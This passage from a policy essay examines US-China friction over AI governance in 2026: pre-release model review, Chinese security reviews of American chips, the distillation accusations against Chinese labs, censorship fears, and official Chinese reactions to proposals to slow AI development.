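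Chinese analysts see political motives in such proposals. In September, Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) reprinted a translated report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report called for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. The Chinese introduction said that warnings like the report's ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. The headline called the proposed assessment *shenhe*, a word that Chinese companies and officials also use for vetting content. A reader used to China's system might mistake the assessment for a decision about whether a model may launch.

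### Chinese reviews of American chips

China has used security reviews against American hardware. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China again. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the CAC published no technical evidence for it.

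The CAC's complaint cited calls in Congress for exported chips to report their location. This matters for safety cooperation because location checks are among the more practical ways to verify an agreement about computing power. A feature that an inspector treats as proof that a chip hasn't moved may look to the chip's owner like a foreign tracking device.

Lutnick had given Beijing another reason to worry when he said that selling American chips to China would leave its developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark reminded people in China of the Opium Wars, according to openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*. Both Chinese reviews also came after the American chip controls of October 2022, and China wanted its own chip industry anyway, so trade rivalry is enough to explain the reviews without any similarity between the two countries' AI rules.

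### The dispute over distillation

A developer might distil a stronger model by sending it a million coding problems and training its own model to imitate the solutions. Developers everywhere use this technique, often on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reported that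 the agencies conceded distillation is a legitimate research technique. They objected to the scale of the companies' distillation and to their taking abilities that American developers restrict.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, that distillation was a neutral technique and that Washington was applying a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, was milder, saying that she hadn't read the reports and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation (*US should refrain from making unfounded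 accusations against China, says FM*, Global Times, 2026).

Chen and Li wrote that the American agencies had provided no evidence. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* described an advisory that listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. Both descriptions could be partly right, because an accusation can be detailed without including records that outsiders can check. American developers hold those records, and releasing them might show the accused companies how to avoid detection.

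The dispute makes cooperation on testing awkward in two ways. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency helped write the advisory and design the American hacking test, so Chinese officials who wanted to discuss the test would have to deal with their accusers. Safety testing can also look a lot like distillation. If a Chinese laboratory sent an American model 100,000 questions to see whether it would help with a cyberattack, the traffic would look much like that from a company copying the model's skills. The American developer would probably block the test too, unless the two governments had agreed on it beforehand.

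The dispute is older than American pre-release review under Trump. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's systems as early as 2024. In April 2026, almost six weeks before Trump signed the review order, the White House made its own accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Commercial rivalry would have produced this dispute even if neither country tested models before release.

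### Censorship

Many Americans object to pre-release review because China uses it to control what people can read. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) imagines how the conditions for approval might grow. A government might first ask a company to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The company would find it hard to refuse because it couldn't earn anything from the model until officials approved it.

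The first steps toward this are already visible. Lutnick wrote in June that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, and federal agencies may buy only models that the government considers ideologically neutral. However, the First Amendment limits what American officials can demand, while China's tests were meant to control content from the start. A contributor to ChinaFile observes that each country has regulated AI much as it regulated the internet, with China controlling information and the United States relying mostly on markets, lawsuits and existing agencies. On that view, the United States could adopt a Chinese tool without using it to control information.

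Loesel doesn't oppose testing itself, and recommends that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The June order as written was quite close to this, except that it relied on the security agencies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a voluntary system will stay voluntary. The government's treatment of Anthropic ten days after the order gave Loesel's side better evidence than it had in May.

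American and Chinese tests also conflict over censorship. The US government's CAISI scores models on how often they agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so an answer that helps a company pass China's filing tests could count against its model in Washington. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. That difference would make sense if Moonshot had trained the model mainly to satisfy Chinese regulators, but the scores alone don't show why it answers differently.

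In this case the similarity between the two systems has an effect of its own. Loesel uses China as a warning, which works only because the American proposal resembled China's system. Opponents of regulation would still have other arguments, such as the delays it could cause, but "Beijing's playbook" is an easy phrase to use against a politician. The similarity does more to create resistance at home to the tools officials would need for common tests than to create new distrust of China.

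### Safety as "denial of technology"

Governments that lack advanced AI worry instead that safety measures could be used to keep it from them. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of China's WAICO, said that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

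American chip controls would provoke this complaint even if there were no safety rules. But pre-release review can also provoke it between allies. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Some in the British government feared that American companies were going along with Washington's protectionism. The Global Times had an obvious interest in repeating the story, and Anthropic's reasons are unclear. Still, rivalry with China can't explain British fears of losing access to American models. American control over early access can make even an ally suspicious, and China has much less reason than Britain to expect generous treatment.

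### Are the talks really about chips?

Some Americans suspect that Beijing cares less about AI safety than about using safety talks to loosen export controls. Some evidence supports this. Chinese officials at the Geneva meeting in 2024 reportedly refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, and looser controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. China has also suspended talks over an unrelated dispute before. In 2022 it halted climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

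A ChinaFile contributor accepts that the critics may be right, but replies that China has paid more attention to AI risks since Geneva and that the two countries agreed on nuclear weapons later that year. Xi's willingness to discuss AI in Shenzhen, just after Washington had tightened access to chips, also counts against the critics. The evidence would be better if Chinese technical experts regularly attended talks that offered them no relief from the chip controls.

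Similar rules do little to deepen or ease this suspicion, because a government can use a meeting on any subject, including climate change, to ask for something else.

### Chinese views of a slowdown

Chinese officials suspect American safety proposals for much the same reason. The Global Times dismissed Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development as a "Cold War script". According to Sheehan and Zhuang, state media argued that Amodei wanted to hold China back with export controls and then use the American lead to write global rules without China. Qi quoted Chinese experts who went further, saying that Americans who called for a slowdown and those who opposed a moratorium both wanted to contain China. On that view, no American position on the speed of AI development could reassure Beijing.

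The timing suggests that Chinese officials objected mainly to the new measures against China that came with the proposal. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang found that these statements got some coverage in the mainstream Chinese press but drew no official response. The attacks began within days of Amodei's essay, which included the measures against China. But the essay also got more attention in general, which could also explain the official response.

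Neither government had adopted a slowdown, so the two countries' rules can't have caused this reaction. The scepticism Sheehan and Zhuang found outside official circles resembled the American debate. Chinese officials who have said nothing against a slowdown can still agree to discuss one without publicly reversing themselves, though Beijing's silence over the summer wasn't approval.
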